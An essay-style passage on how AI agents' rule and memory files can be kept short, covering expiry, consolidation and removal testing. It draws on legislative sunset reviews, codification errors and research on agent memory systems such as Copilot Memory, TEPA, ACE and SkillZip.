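A team that renews almost every rule ends up with a very long file and a lot of reviewing. The formula treats all rules alike, whereas a good reviewer would always renew the needed rules and drop the rest. But a reviewer who must check 100 rules at every commit is unlikely to be that selective.

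### Routine renewal in Texas

The Texas legislature created its sunset process in 1977, partly to limit the expansion of government, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2023). In most cases, an agency under review closes automatically unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. The commission's earlier guide (2008) described a 12-year cycle covering more than 150 agencies.

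Most agencies survive sunset review. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7% of that number, and abolished another 54 but transferred or consolidated their work. It abolished 10 of 54 agencies in the first two rounds, according to the commission's *Final Report to the 66th Legislature* and the report that followed it, but only one of 25 in 2001, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 77th Legislature*. The rate may have fallen because renewal became routine, or because the first reviews removed the agencies that were easiest to do without.

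The deadline does more to force reviews than to close agencies. When the Sunset Commission reviewed Texas's alcohol regulator in 2018–19, it found laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the reform that followed cut the types of licence and permit from 75 to 36. Even when the state abolishes an agency, the agency's work can continue. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, then gave the lottery to another department. The Sunset Commission itself estimates that the process has returned $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission since 1985.

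Texas also limits how many bodies come up for review at once. In the 2024–25 cycle, the Sunset Advisory Commission's staff evaluated just 13. In 2005 the legislature gave two agencies only two more years because it wanted further study, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 79th Legislature* (2005).

Other states found sunset reviews harder to sustain. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Roughly a dozen of them later repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few sizable agencies.

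### When too much expires at once

Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most regulations and similar instruments expire on the first 1 April or 1 October at least ten years after they are registered. Older instruments had been registered in bulk and many would have expired together, so Parliament changed the law in 2012 to spread out the dates. The Attorney-General can also postpone an expiry or give related instruments a common date so that a department can review them together. These adjustments have kept the scheme workable, but each postponement keeps an unreviewed instrument in force.

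The US Department of Health and Human Services tried something similar on a tighter schedule. In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, it published the SUNSET rule. Most of its regulations would have expired after ten years unless officials assessed them in time, though older ones had a five-year grace period. Officials would have had to assess thousands of regulations on top of their ordinary work. Opponents sued, the new administration postponed the rule, and the department withdrew it in 2022 before anything had expired. The American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) recalls this attempt in discussing more recent ones.

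Britain came closer to losing laws by accident. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have ended most of the law retained from its EU membership at the end of 2023, unless ministers chose to save it. Nobody had a complete list. The government's catalogue grew from about 2,400 items to about 4,800 while the bill was before Parliament, and any law missing from it could have lapsed without anyone deciding that it should. In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry date and instead listed about 600 laws to revoke. The business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, explained that officials had been concentrating on which laws to preserve rather than on reform.

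Idaho's regulations lapse each year unless the legislature renews them, which it had done routinely until 2019. That April, the two chambers disagreed over their powers to reject regulations and adjourned without passing the renewal. The whole code, more than 8,000 pages, was due to expire on 1 July. The governor, Brad Little, told agencies to decide which rules they needed and reissued most of the code as temporary rules. By the end of the year, his office reported that it had cut or simplified about three quarters of the rules. Many of the simplifications were minor edits, but the deadline prompted a review that decades of routine renewal had not. It worked because the governor could reissue the rules before the lapse hurt anyone. An agent's owner can do much the same by deleting an instruction file and restoring the instructions that prove necessary.

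### Executive Order 14270

In April 2025, President Trump ordered ten agencies and subagencies to put a one-year expiry date on existing energy regulations. Any regulation they did not extend would end by 30 September 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America’s Energy Regulations* (2025). The law firm Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) compares the order to Texas's sunset law. But Texas spreads its reviews over 12 years, while the order gave agencies about six months to issue the expiry dates and a year to decide what to extend.

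The agencies that regulate electricity, gas and nuclear power responded by narrowing the order. The order applied only where consistent with other law and exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorised. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy”* (2025) listed 53 regulations that the commission considered outdated, little used or duplicative. Seventeen of them implemented parts of a gas law that Congress had already repealed. Officials had chosen the 53 regulations before setting the expiry date, so the sunset provision in effect repealed them with a year's notice.

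Even this short list contained mistakes. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission removed the expiry date from its guidance on smart-grid standards after receiving a serious objection. Two months later, it removed an expiry date it had mistakenly attached to another provision. If nobody had noticed, the clerical error could have ended a regulation that no official had meant to drop.

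The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) also left out the vast majority of that agency's regulations. Its list included a procedure for early review of reactor sites, last used in the 1970s, and two kinds of hearing that had never been used. It also included a safety rule that requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large aircraft. The commission argued that newer regulations covered the same danger and that the gain in safety no longer justified the cost. It received eleven comments, some of which raised significant objections to including the aircraft rule, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) withdrew that rule's expiry date. The commission decided only that it should answer the objections before ending the rule, not that the rule is needed. That is reasonable for a safeguard against an event that might never happen.

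The Department of Energy tried to go further with *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which would have set expiry dates for regulations in 28 parts of the federal code. Officials could have extended a regulation any number of times, but never to a date more than five years away. A group of states objected in the State Attorneys General's *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026) that the department had not justified using a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. The department withdrew the measure in July 2026 but could still adopt a companion proposal through the ordinary process, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

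So none of the three agencies' sunset measures had ended a regulation by the original deadline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's sunset dates fall on 5 December 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fall on 8 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026).

An agent's owner has an easier job than any of these officials, because a model can reassess 39 rules in a minute and no state will sue the owner over R2. But that speed also makes it easier to renew rules routinely, especially if the agent that wrote a rule also decides whether to renew it. Rules are still just as likely to be lost by accident, since an owner who rarely reads the file won't notice when a line disappears.

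### GitHub's 28 days

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has the best-documented expiry system for agents. Its Copilot Memory feature stores each user's preferences and facts about a code repository, including project-specific rules. An example entry from GitHub contains the rule that an interface's version number must match in three places. The entry also includes citations to those three lines of code and the reason for the rule, which is that a mismatch can cause failures or subtle bugs.

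At the start of a session, the software loads the repository's most recent entries. Before relying on one, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines and check that they still support it. If the code contradicts the entry, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. If the entry is still accurate and proves useful, the agent can store it again, which refreshes its date. GitHub had considered a separate service to merge entries and remove stale ones, but judged it too complex and expensive at its scale.

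GitHub has changed how it describes expiry. In its first announcement, it described entries as "automatically expired after 28 days", and it repeated this in March in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). In its current documentation, GitHub says the limit applies only to unused entries and that the timer may reset when Copilot successfully checks and uses one. The system itself may have changed less than the description, since agents could already refresh an entry by storing it again.

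According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, agents can now also upvote entries they have verified, or downvote outdated ones and store replacements. If a user asks the agent to forget something, the agent only downvotes the entry, and the user has to open the settings to delete it permanently. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a May update that made Copilot direct these users to the right page. The update also let administrators switch the feature off for a repository, which stops agents from reading the stored facts but doesn't delete them.

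GitHub tested the feature on developers by giving memory to some and not to others:

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's proposed changes that developers accepted | 83% | 90% |
| Positive feedback on code-review comments | 75% | 77% |

Both differences were highly statistically significant. But they show the effect of the whole feature, and GitHub has published no comparison with versions that keep entries for 90 days or forever. So the 28-day limit could be helping, doing nothing, or deleting useful entries.

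The company also planted false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. In every test case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the entry. This is encouraging, although a citation to a missing line is easy to catch. A harder test would use a real citation that supports only part of the rule, as the owner's remark about paper supports part of R5. User preferences lack this protection because, although their citations may quote the user, no code can confirm that the user still agrees. Copilot has to rely on its own judgement there.

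### Agents and outdated rules

GitHub's design depends on the agent checking an entry before using it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can check only some of its inherited memories. Each agent received six one-line memories about a business and could look up the source records for two of them. One memory stated that a certain discount had lost customers and should not be repeated. In some episodes, a newer record had withdrawn this ban, but the memory still contained it. The agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which gave it a reason to offer the discount again.

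The agents looked up the ban's source in only about one episode in five. When the ban was out of date, they followed it anyway in 77% of episodes in the main run, and in 75% both in a repeat and in a second scenario about choosing a vendor. They made this mistake almost entirely because they didn't know the ban was out of date. In the main run, agents that happened to look up the record followed the current version in all 32 cases, while the rest did so in 2 of 118. When Nakayashiki used one of the two look-ups to give agents that record, correct decisions rose from 34 of 150 to 145. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

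Adding the date of the latest record to each memory didn't measurably help agents choose the right one to check. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the possible actions raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. But in that test the outdated ban was the one that blocked the tempting action, so an agent following the same instruction elsewhere could use up its checks on bans that are still valid. Allowing more look-ups also helped. With four look-ups for the six memories, agents checked the ban in 89% of episodes.

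The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often agents would break a rule that had expired by mistake. When Nakayashiki removed a still-valid ban from the memory, agents broke it 21 to 23% of the time, so an outdated ban misled agents more than three times as often as a missing one. Much of the difference probably arose because agents without the ban looked up the source far more often, in about 70% of episodes, and could rediscover the ban there. An expired rule with no surviving record would be harder to recover. The scenarios were also artificial and don't show how often rules go out of date in practice.

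Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, show that outdated memories can be worse than none. In their simulation, a program had to choose the right tool for each task. For a while the same tools kept working, and then the correct choices reversed. During the reversal, the methods succeeded at these rates:

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Keep everything | 21.0% |
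| Overwrite an entry after a new success | 21.0% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Overwriting didn't help because the program kept choosing the old tool and so had no new success to record. Ranking the memories by recency did no better than keeping everything.

TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and counts the evidence for and against it. If s observations have supported the entry and f have contradicted it, its score is

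q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On that test alone, an entry with 20 past successes would be retired only at its 49th failure, because 48 failures leave q at exactly 0.3 (21/70). TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 34%, once it has at least three outcomes. Retired entries stay in an archive, where the owner can inspect them and the system can restore them.

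These results show that the mechanism works when the facts are clear-cut. An ordinary program made the choices in the reversal tests, so those tests don't measure how a language model would weigh an old note against new evidence. In a separate test on changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out entries before adopting them did about as well overall as a setup with no memory. Keeping everything also worked well until the reversal, so the harm from doing so depends on how often the facts change.

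### Rules that seldom apply

R2 and R6 are a good test of any expiry system. The system should let R2 lapse once supplier K becomes reliable, but it must keep R6, which protects the customer list, even if no supplier asks for the list for years.

Expiry by disuse handles R6 badly. If occasions to apply a rule come at random, on average once every d days, the chance that 28 days pass without one is e^(−28/d):

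| Average time between uses | Chance of going 28 days unused |
|---|---|
| One week | 2% |
| One month | 39% |
| One year | 93% |

A longer time limit only delays the problem. With a one-year limit, a rule that applies once a year on average still has a 37% chance of lapsing in its first year. Systems that let memories fade gradually have the same difficulty. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which retention falls as e^(−λt), where t is the time since the last reinforcement and λ sets the speed of decay, and reports keeping more than 70% of high-value content. That may be good enough for a customer-service assistant's records, but it doesn't show that the system would keep a rule whose absence, even once, could expose every customer.

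It is also hard to tell when an agent has used a prohibition. If the agent writes to suppliers every day and never mentions the customer list, R6 may have prevented a leak each time or made no difference. Uses of R2 are easier to count, because it affects an order whenever K has the best offer. A disuse timer would therefore tend to keep R2, which is outdated, and delete R6, which is important.

Waiting for evidence can also fail, because R2 stops the agent from ordering from K and so from seeing K's later deliveries. A system like TEPA, which retires an entry when experience contradicts it, might never retire R2. In the purchasing file, R4 happens to solve this by sending printer orders to K from May onwards. Without such an exception, the owner would need outside information or a trial order to check R2.

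The three ways of ending a rule would treat R2 and R6 as follows:

| What ends the rule | R2: no orders from K | R6: protect the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Age of 90 days | Lapses on 10 May | Lapses on 13 December |
| 28 days without use | Survives while K keeps making good offers | Probably lapses on 12 October |
| Its reason no longer holds | Lapses after three months of punctual deliveries, if someone can observe them | Stays |

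Ending rules when their reasons lapse gives the best results, but it needs a recorded reason and somebody to check it. Copilot Memory can do this for facts about code because the evidence is in the repository. Checking a supplier's reliability or an owner's wishes takes more work. Expiry by age is crude, but it needs no recorded reason, and it would have given K another chance without anyone remembering the late delivery. It would also have removed R2 eight days before the agent wrote R4, so the two would never have conflicted.

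An owner can combine these methods by asking what would happen if a rule lapsed by mistake. Protected rules such as R1 and R6 should never expire automatically. Rules the agent guessed after a single failure, such as R2, can expire soon, as long as lapsed rules are archived. Permissions are the safest rules to let expire. If R5 expired after a month, the agent would ask about the next order of paper, and the owner could renew the permission in one sentence, this time limiting it to paper.

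## Consolidation: rewriting many rules as fewer

Consolidation replaces many overlapping rules with one shorter text meant to have the same effect. If it succeeds, the agent behaves as before and has less to read.

A consolidation is faithful if the new rules allow exactly the same actions as the old ones in every situation. Any other rewrite is a revision. An owner may well want a revision but should know about it, because someone who approves a "tidied" file usually assumes that its rules still mean the same thing.

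### How law keeps the two apart

In the United Kingdom, a consolidation bill restates the law from several Acts in one new Act and repeals the old ones. A joint committee of both Houses checks that the bill only reproduces existing law, and Parliament then passes it with very little debate. A 1949 law lets drafters include corrections and minor improvements, but new policy has to go through the ordinary process.

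Sometimes old laws don't fit together without changes, and Parliament can make those changes first, in a separate Act. Sentencing law in England and Wales was once spread over dozens of Acts. The barrister Robert Banks examined 262 appeal cases from 2012 and found that judges had passed unlawful sentences in 95 of them. (The rate for all sentences was presumably lower, since these were all appeals.) In 2020 Parliament passed a short Act of amendments and then the consolidation itself, the Sentencing Act 2020. Anyone worried about a change of substance could check the short Act instead of hundreds of pages of restated law.

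The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, also proposes repealing laws that no longer have any practical use. A 2013 Act based on its work repealed 817 whole Acts, including 38 about railways in British India and the wider East Indies. These repeals remove text without replacing it, but they too are meant to change nothing in practice. The Commission therefore researches each law and consults the people it might affect before proposing a repeal.

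When Congress re-enacts a title of the United States Code through positive-law codification, the drafting office must preserve Congress's original policy but may remove ambiguities, contradictions and other imperfections. This leaves room for judgement, because a drafter who removes a contradiction has to decide which rule to keep.

### The clause that disappeared in 1874

The first attempt to codify all federal law shows what can go wrong. Until the 1870s, the government published federal laws only in the order Congress passed them, so readers had to work out for themselves which laws had amended or repealed others. Congress hired experts to arrange the surviving law by subject and told them not to change its substance. It then enacted the result, the Revised Statutes of 1874, and repealed the earlier laws.

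One of those earlier laws was the Civil Rights Act of 1871, whose surviving provision, Section 1983, lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The original made officials liable regardless of any state "law, statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage" to the contrary. The revisers left that clause out, and nobody knows why. They may have thought it unnecessary, since the Constitution already makes federal law override state law.

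In *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, Reinert (2023) argues that the missing clause undermines qualified immunity, the doctrine that protects officials from such lawsuits unless they violated "clearly established law". The doctrine grew out of *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), in which the Supreme Court allowed police officers a good-faith defence. The Court reasoned that the Congress of 1871 would have said so if it had wanted to abolish the immunities officials already had under judge-made common law. Reinert replies that Congress did say so, in the clause the revisers dropped. The Court in *Pierson* took the good-faith defence from Mississippi law, the kind of state law the clause had overridden.

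Reinert also answers the objection that common law in 1871 belonged to no particular state. Federal courts did apply a general common law to matters such as commercial contracts, but they treated the liability of local officials as a question of state law.

The strongest reply is in *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Congress itself enacted the 1874 text and repealed the old one, so the omission is now the law. The same revision also added words to Section 1983, apparently by accident. The 1871 Act covered only rights under the Constitution, but the 1874 version covers rights under the "Constitution and laws". In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced the added words and let people sue over violations of federal statutes. If courts must follow the addition, they should presumably follow the omission too.

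Some of Reinert's supporters don't address the fact that Congress voted for the revised text. Cato Institute's *Judge Willett Concurrence Highlights Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, for example, describes the omission as an unauthorized change by the reviser. But Congress's vote settles only which words are in force. If the revisers weren't supposed to change the law's substance, the lost clause is still good evidence of what the remaining words meant. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, courts sometimes ignore a codifier's mistake and sometimes enforce it. Reinert also argues separately that by 1871 courts no longer had a secure basis for presuming that statutes leave the common law in place, and had never used that presumption to add a defence to a right that a statute created.

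### The provision that Congress had not repealed

In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people to sell insurance. The quotation marks in the Act made this provision look like part of an existing section about banks' debts. Two years later Congress replaced that section with a version that didn't mention insurance, which seemed to repeal the provision. The compilers of the US Code eventually left the provision out, but bank regulators kept applying it, and in 1982 Congress amended it as if it were still in force.

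In the 1980s, regulators let a bank sell insurance to customers across the country from its branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of about 500 people. Insurance agents sued. They hadn't argued that the provision the regulators relied on was no longer law, but the appeals court raised the question itself and ruled that Congress had repealed the provision in 1918.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *US National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993). It concluded from the structure and subject of the 1916 Act that the quotation marks were in the wrong place. The provision belonged to the Federal Reserve Act, which the 1918 amendment hadn't touched, so it had remained law.

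The Court could correct this mistake because Congress had never enacted that title of the Code as law, so the original Acts remained authoritative and the compilers' omission had no legal force. In 1874, by contrast, Congress repealed the originals, so a court that finds a mistake in the Revised Statutes can't simply go back to the earlier text.

Keeping the old text authoritative is therefore a good safeguard, and Congress did this for the first US Code in 1926. But careful readers then have to check two texts. Legislatures can also pass correction acts, but these fix only the errors that somebody notices. Congress passed two for the Revised Statutes, in 1875 and 1877, and neither restored the missing civil rights clause.

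British consolidation Acts come with tables that show which old provision each new section came from and where each old provision went. An old provision with no destination was either dropped as obsolete or left out by mistake. But these tables mostly track sections and subsections. Such a table would have shown that the 1871 provision had a place in the Revised Statutes, even though 16 of its words were missing. Somebody would have had to trace every clause to catch that error.

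### Context collapse

Most agents that consolidate their own notes have no such safeguards. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a system in which a model solves a problem with the help of its notes and then rewrites them:

new notes = Cur(old notes, problem, proposed solution)

Cur is the curator, usually the same model with different instructions. It doesn't have access to the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution is worth keeping. Its output replaces the old notes, so anything it leaves out is lost.

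This can work very well when one method solves most of the problems. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles without notes and 99% with a version of the system that used notes and also looked up similar past problems. It had discovered a short program that tries every combination and kept it in its notes.

But models find it hard to reproduce a long text accurately. Suzgun and colleagues saw some models write "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the content. The next curator would then receive that note without the material it referred to.

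In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a more drastic loss, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes. This was a single case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

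ACE avoids rewriting its whole playbook. It stores the playbook as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the entry has helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model extracts lessons from the attempt and another turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code then inserts these without changing the wording of existing entries. A separate step removes entries that nearly duplicate others.

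Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld's standard tasks with and without these itemised edits. It averaged 70.3% with them and 56.9% when it rewrote the whole playbook instead. An agent with no playbook averaged 53.3%, so full rewriting lost about four fifths of the gain from having a playbook.

On a task of labelling financial documents, ACE performed about as well with its playbook limited to 10,000 tokens (78.6%) as with a limit of 100,000 (78.3%). How a system shortens its notes may therefore matter more than their final length.

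Full rewriting isn't always worse. With GPT-6-Sol, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet both reached 78% accuracy on CLR-Bench, the hidden-rule test from Qiu and colleagues. But that test allows at most 12 updates in each series of tasks, and the collapse on AppWorld came after 60 steps.

### Rewriting the same notes again and again

Even without a sudden collapse, repeated rewriting can slowly damage notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes. They gave it the solutions and had it write general lessons from them. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, but when it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6% by the tenth round. The solutions were correct throughout, so the damage must have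 come from how the model rewrote its notes.

A further experiment used a longer series of puzzles and changed what the model could do at each update:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
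| Keep the full record of each puzzle, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but their results suggest at least as strongly that poor lessons mislead the model when it writes new ones. Banning rewrites raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries as well added another 20. Misleading lessons would also explain why the option to delete entries helped so much.

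Better models don't entirely avoid the problem. When a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 had full control of its notes, its accuracy rose from 78% without notes to 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Three other models showed the same rise and fall. These notes were lessons about puzzles, though, and a plain command such as R6 may be easier to preserve.

The results still support keeping the original evidence, as lawyers keep the original Acts. For a self-extending rule set, that evidence is the owner's remark or the failure behind each rule. If the purchasing agent rewords R5 ten times, each version may move further from what the owner said about paper. If it goes back to the remark each time, it at least starts from the owner's own words.

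### Moving text out of the main file

Some of the text in a skill can be moved out of the agent's context window without being deleted. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,107 passages from 90 publicly available skills. Only 38.5% were rules for the agent to act on. Another 40.7% were background, including the reasons for rules, 12.9% were examples, 7.6% were templates, and just 0.3% repeated other text.

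SkillReducer shortens the rules and keeps them in the main file. It condenses the other material and moves it to separate files, with a note on when the agent should open each one. It then generates five tasks for each skill and compares how well an agent does them using the original and the shortened version. If the agent does worse with the shortened version, SkillReducer moves the missing passages back into the main file and tries again, up to twice.

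Across 600 skills, this method cut the main text by 39% on average. Agents did at least as well with 86% of the shortened skills as with the originals, and the average score rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.742. Gao and colleagues attribute only about a third of the losses to the shortening. The usual cause of those losses was an example that contained an unstated rule. Suppose every sample order in a purchasing skill has a budget code in its subject line, but no rule requires one. If the samples are moved to another file, the agent may stop including the code.

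Moving the reasons to a separate file is consistent with Chakrabarti's finding that reasons help the maintainer but not the working agent. But SkillReducer also summarises this background, so a maintainer could lose details such as the owner's exact words. Five generated tasks may also fail to test a rule that applies only once a year.

### SkillZip: the shortest text that covers everything

In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills grew when agents revised them over five rounds on three benchmarks. The skills grew to 5.6, 3.1 and 6.7 times their original length, or about 5.2 times on average. Much of the new text repeated existing rules in other places or copied a whole procedure to change one step.

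SkillZip tries to remove this repetition without running any tasks:

1. **Parse.** A model breaks the skill into separate requirements and cites the passage behind each one. It records the type of requirement (for example, a step, a prohibition or an output format), its scope and any condition attached to it.
2. **Lock.** If the model can't interpret a passage confidently, the system copies it word for word and doesn't allow later steps to delete it.
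3. **Match.** The system looks for requirements of the same type that mean the same thing. It treats conflicting requirements as possible exceptions and doesn't merge them.
4. **Choose.** An ordinary program looks for the shortest combination that covers every requirement.
5. **Write.** The program turns this combination back into a readable skill. An optional check parses the result again and restores anything missing.

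The fourth step minimises

L(K) + L(R | K)

where K is the set of shared rules and procedures, R is whatever the text has to state separately, and L measures length. The program may consider only combinations that cover every requirement from the first step. Sharing a procedure saves space only if defining it once and referring to it takes fewer words than repeating it. If a 20-word approval procedure appears in four places, the copies take 80 words. A 22-word definition and four 3-word references take 34. For a 6-word procedure that appears twice, a similar definition and references would take 14 words instead of 12, so SkillZip would leave the copies alone.

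Bai and colleagues tested the shortened skills with three models on web searches, advanced mathematics and spreadsheets. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

| Skill | Average score | Text removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | n/a |
| Written by people | 0.525 | n/a |
| Extended by the agent | 0.570 | 0% |
| Extended, then shortened by SkillReducer | 0.544 | 9.2% |
| Extended, then shortened by SkillZip | 0.577 | 31.2% |

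SkillZip scored higher than the full skill in five combinations and lower in four. For the strongest model, Qwen3.7-Max, all three scores were slightly lower. So the shortened skills kept their value on average, but the small rise from 0.570 to 0.577 is weak evidence that shortening improved them.

SkillReducer had less to remove here, because skills that an agent has extended after failures contain less background than ordinary ones. SkillZip was also about 3.5 times faster, since SkillReducer needed 40 to 80 trial runs for each skill.

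Even so, removing repetition reverses only part of the growth. If a skill has grown to 5.2 times its original length, cutting it by 31.2% still leaves it at about 3.6 times the original. The remaining growth may be useful new requirements or surplus that SkillZip isn't designed to find.

### What the guarantee leaves out

SkillZip guarantees that it will keep every requirement its parser finds, even one that applies only once a year. This is an advantage over methods that rely on sample tasks. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the parser might misunderstand a passage, and that two texts with the same parsed requirements might still lead a model to behave differently. Locking protects passages that the parser flags as unclear, but not those it misreads without flagging.

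Their own example illustrates the second problem. A mathematics skill contained an instruction about invalid solutions, "do not list them in the final" answer box. The shortened version reads "do not list final" followed by the command for the box, which could be taken literally as an instruction to leave out the boxed answer. The change evidently did not mislead the model, since its score on the mathematics test rose from 0.392 to 0.435.

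The guarantee also doesn't apply to the reasons for rules. SkillZip treats them as supporting evidence and may drop them from the skill once the requirements are covered. A companion file links each requirement to its source, so an owner should keep that file and the original text.

SkillZip also does not evaluate whether a requirement is worth keeping. It would preserve the requirement to use "wilderness" five times as carefully as the one protecting the customer list. As with a British consolidation bill, someone else still has to decide what to repeal.

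### Compressing early or late

SkillZip can also process each addition as the agent makes it. If the addition only repeats an existing requirement, the system adds no text. Otherwise it refines an existing rule, adds a new one or reorganises the nearby text. It also periodically checks the whole skill for repetition.

Bai and colleagues tested this over 16 rounds on the mathematics tasks. Without compression, the skills grew to between 2.5 and 3.7 times their original length, depending on the model. With compression from the first round, they grew to only 1.6 to 1.9 times, and accuracy was the same or slightly better. Starting compression in the eighth round helped less. With the model Kimi K2.6, for instance, the skill ended at 2.6 times its original length, compared with 1.9 times for the early start.

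This seems to conflict with the finding of Zhang, Lin and colleagues that a single pass over all the evidence works better than frequent updates, but the two systems update differently. In the puzzle experiments, a model drew new general lessons at each update and could freely reword old ones. In SkillZip, a separate process decides what the agent has learned, and each update has to keep every requirement already on the list. The SkillZip test was also much shorter, at 16 rounds compared with 400 steps in the puzzle experiments. Frequent consolidation therefore looks reasonable if a program checks that nothing has gone missing, but risky if a model rewrites the file each time without that check.

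### Merging R2 and R4

The owner should confirm that the purchasing agent's R4 ("Order printer supplies from supplier K") is an exception to R2 ("Do not order from supplier K") before anyone merges the two rules. Similarly, Parliament amended sentencing law before restating it.

The merged rule from the five-rule example, "Order printer supplies, and nothing else, from supplier K", is a good consolidation, with 9 words instead of 12. A bad one is "Order only printer supplies from supplier K", which has 7 words and looks almost the same. The difference appears when one lists every kind of order:

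| Order | R2, with R4 as an exception | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer supplies from K | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Printer supplies from another supplier | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Other goods from K | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Other goods from another supplier | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The bad version keeps the ban but turns R4's requirement into a permission. Because R3 requires the agent to take the cheapest quote, the agent would then buy toner elsewhere whenever K was more expensive. If the owner tested the new wording only on orders where K was cheapest, the owner would miss the mistake because the agent would behave as before.

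The merged rule also needs a record of its origins, because its two halves have different reasons and may expire at different times:

| Part of the merged rule | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Printer supplies from K | R4, 18 May 2026 | A shortage |
| Nothing else from K | R2, 9 February 2026 | A late delivery |

When the shortage ends, the owner can drop the first half and decide separately whether K has become reliable. Without this record, a maintainer would see one rule with no obvious reason and would have to keep or delete both halves together. Merging conflicting rules under a new condition, as TTSE does, would go further than consolidation. A condition such as "during an urgent shortage" would change which orders the agent may place.

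## Review and repeal: testing rules by removal, and deciding who may delete them

Consolidation keeps every requirement, so somebody still has to find the rules an agent no longer needs and delete them. An owner can look for these by experiment, using a removal test, which researchers call ablation:

1. Collect tasks in which the rule ought to matter, along with some ordinary ones, and decide how to score the results.
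2. Run the agent on these tasks with the full rule set.
3. Delete one rule and run the same tasks again with the same model and tools.
4. If the results are worse, restore the rule. Otherwise leave it out and test the next rule against the shortened file.

Each version needs many runs because a model doesn't behave the same way every time. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 95% of orders correctly with a rule and 85% without it. With 20 orders per version, the owner would expect 19 and 17 successes, a gap that chance could easily produce. The owner would need about 140 orders per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

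Chakrabarti used removal tests to check the reference sets in the IFEval experiments, which consist of the benchmark's own instructions. Removing surplus rules made the sets about 16% smaller, while the share of requirements met fell only from 85.6% to 85.4%. But each set had only two or three rules, so the tests took far less work than they would for a real file.

### Two blind spots

One blind spot is duplicate rules, such as R1 and the copy of it imagined earlier, which both require the owner's approval above $500. Suppose both are in the file and the owner runs 100 test orders, ten of them above $500:

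| Rules in the file | Large orders on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| R1 and the duplicate | 10 of 10 |
| Only the duplicate | 10 of 10 |
| Only R1 | 10 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 |

Each rule looks useless when the owner tests it against the full file. Step 4 avoids this mistake, but the owner still deletes whichever rule they test first. They should therefore test the agent's duplicate first, so that R1 stays.

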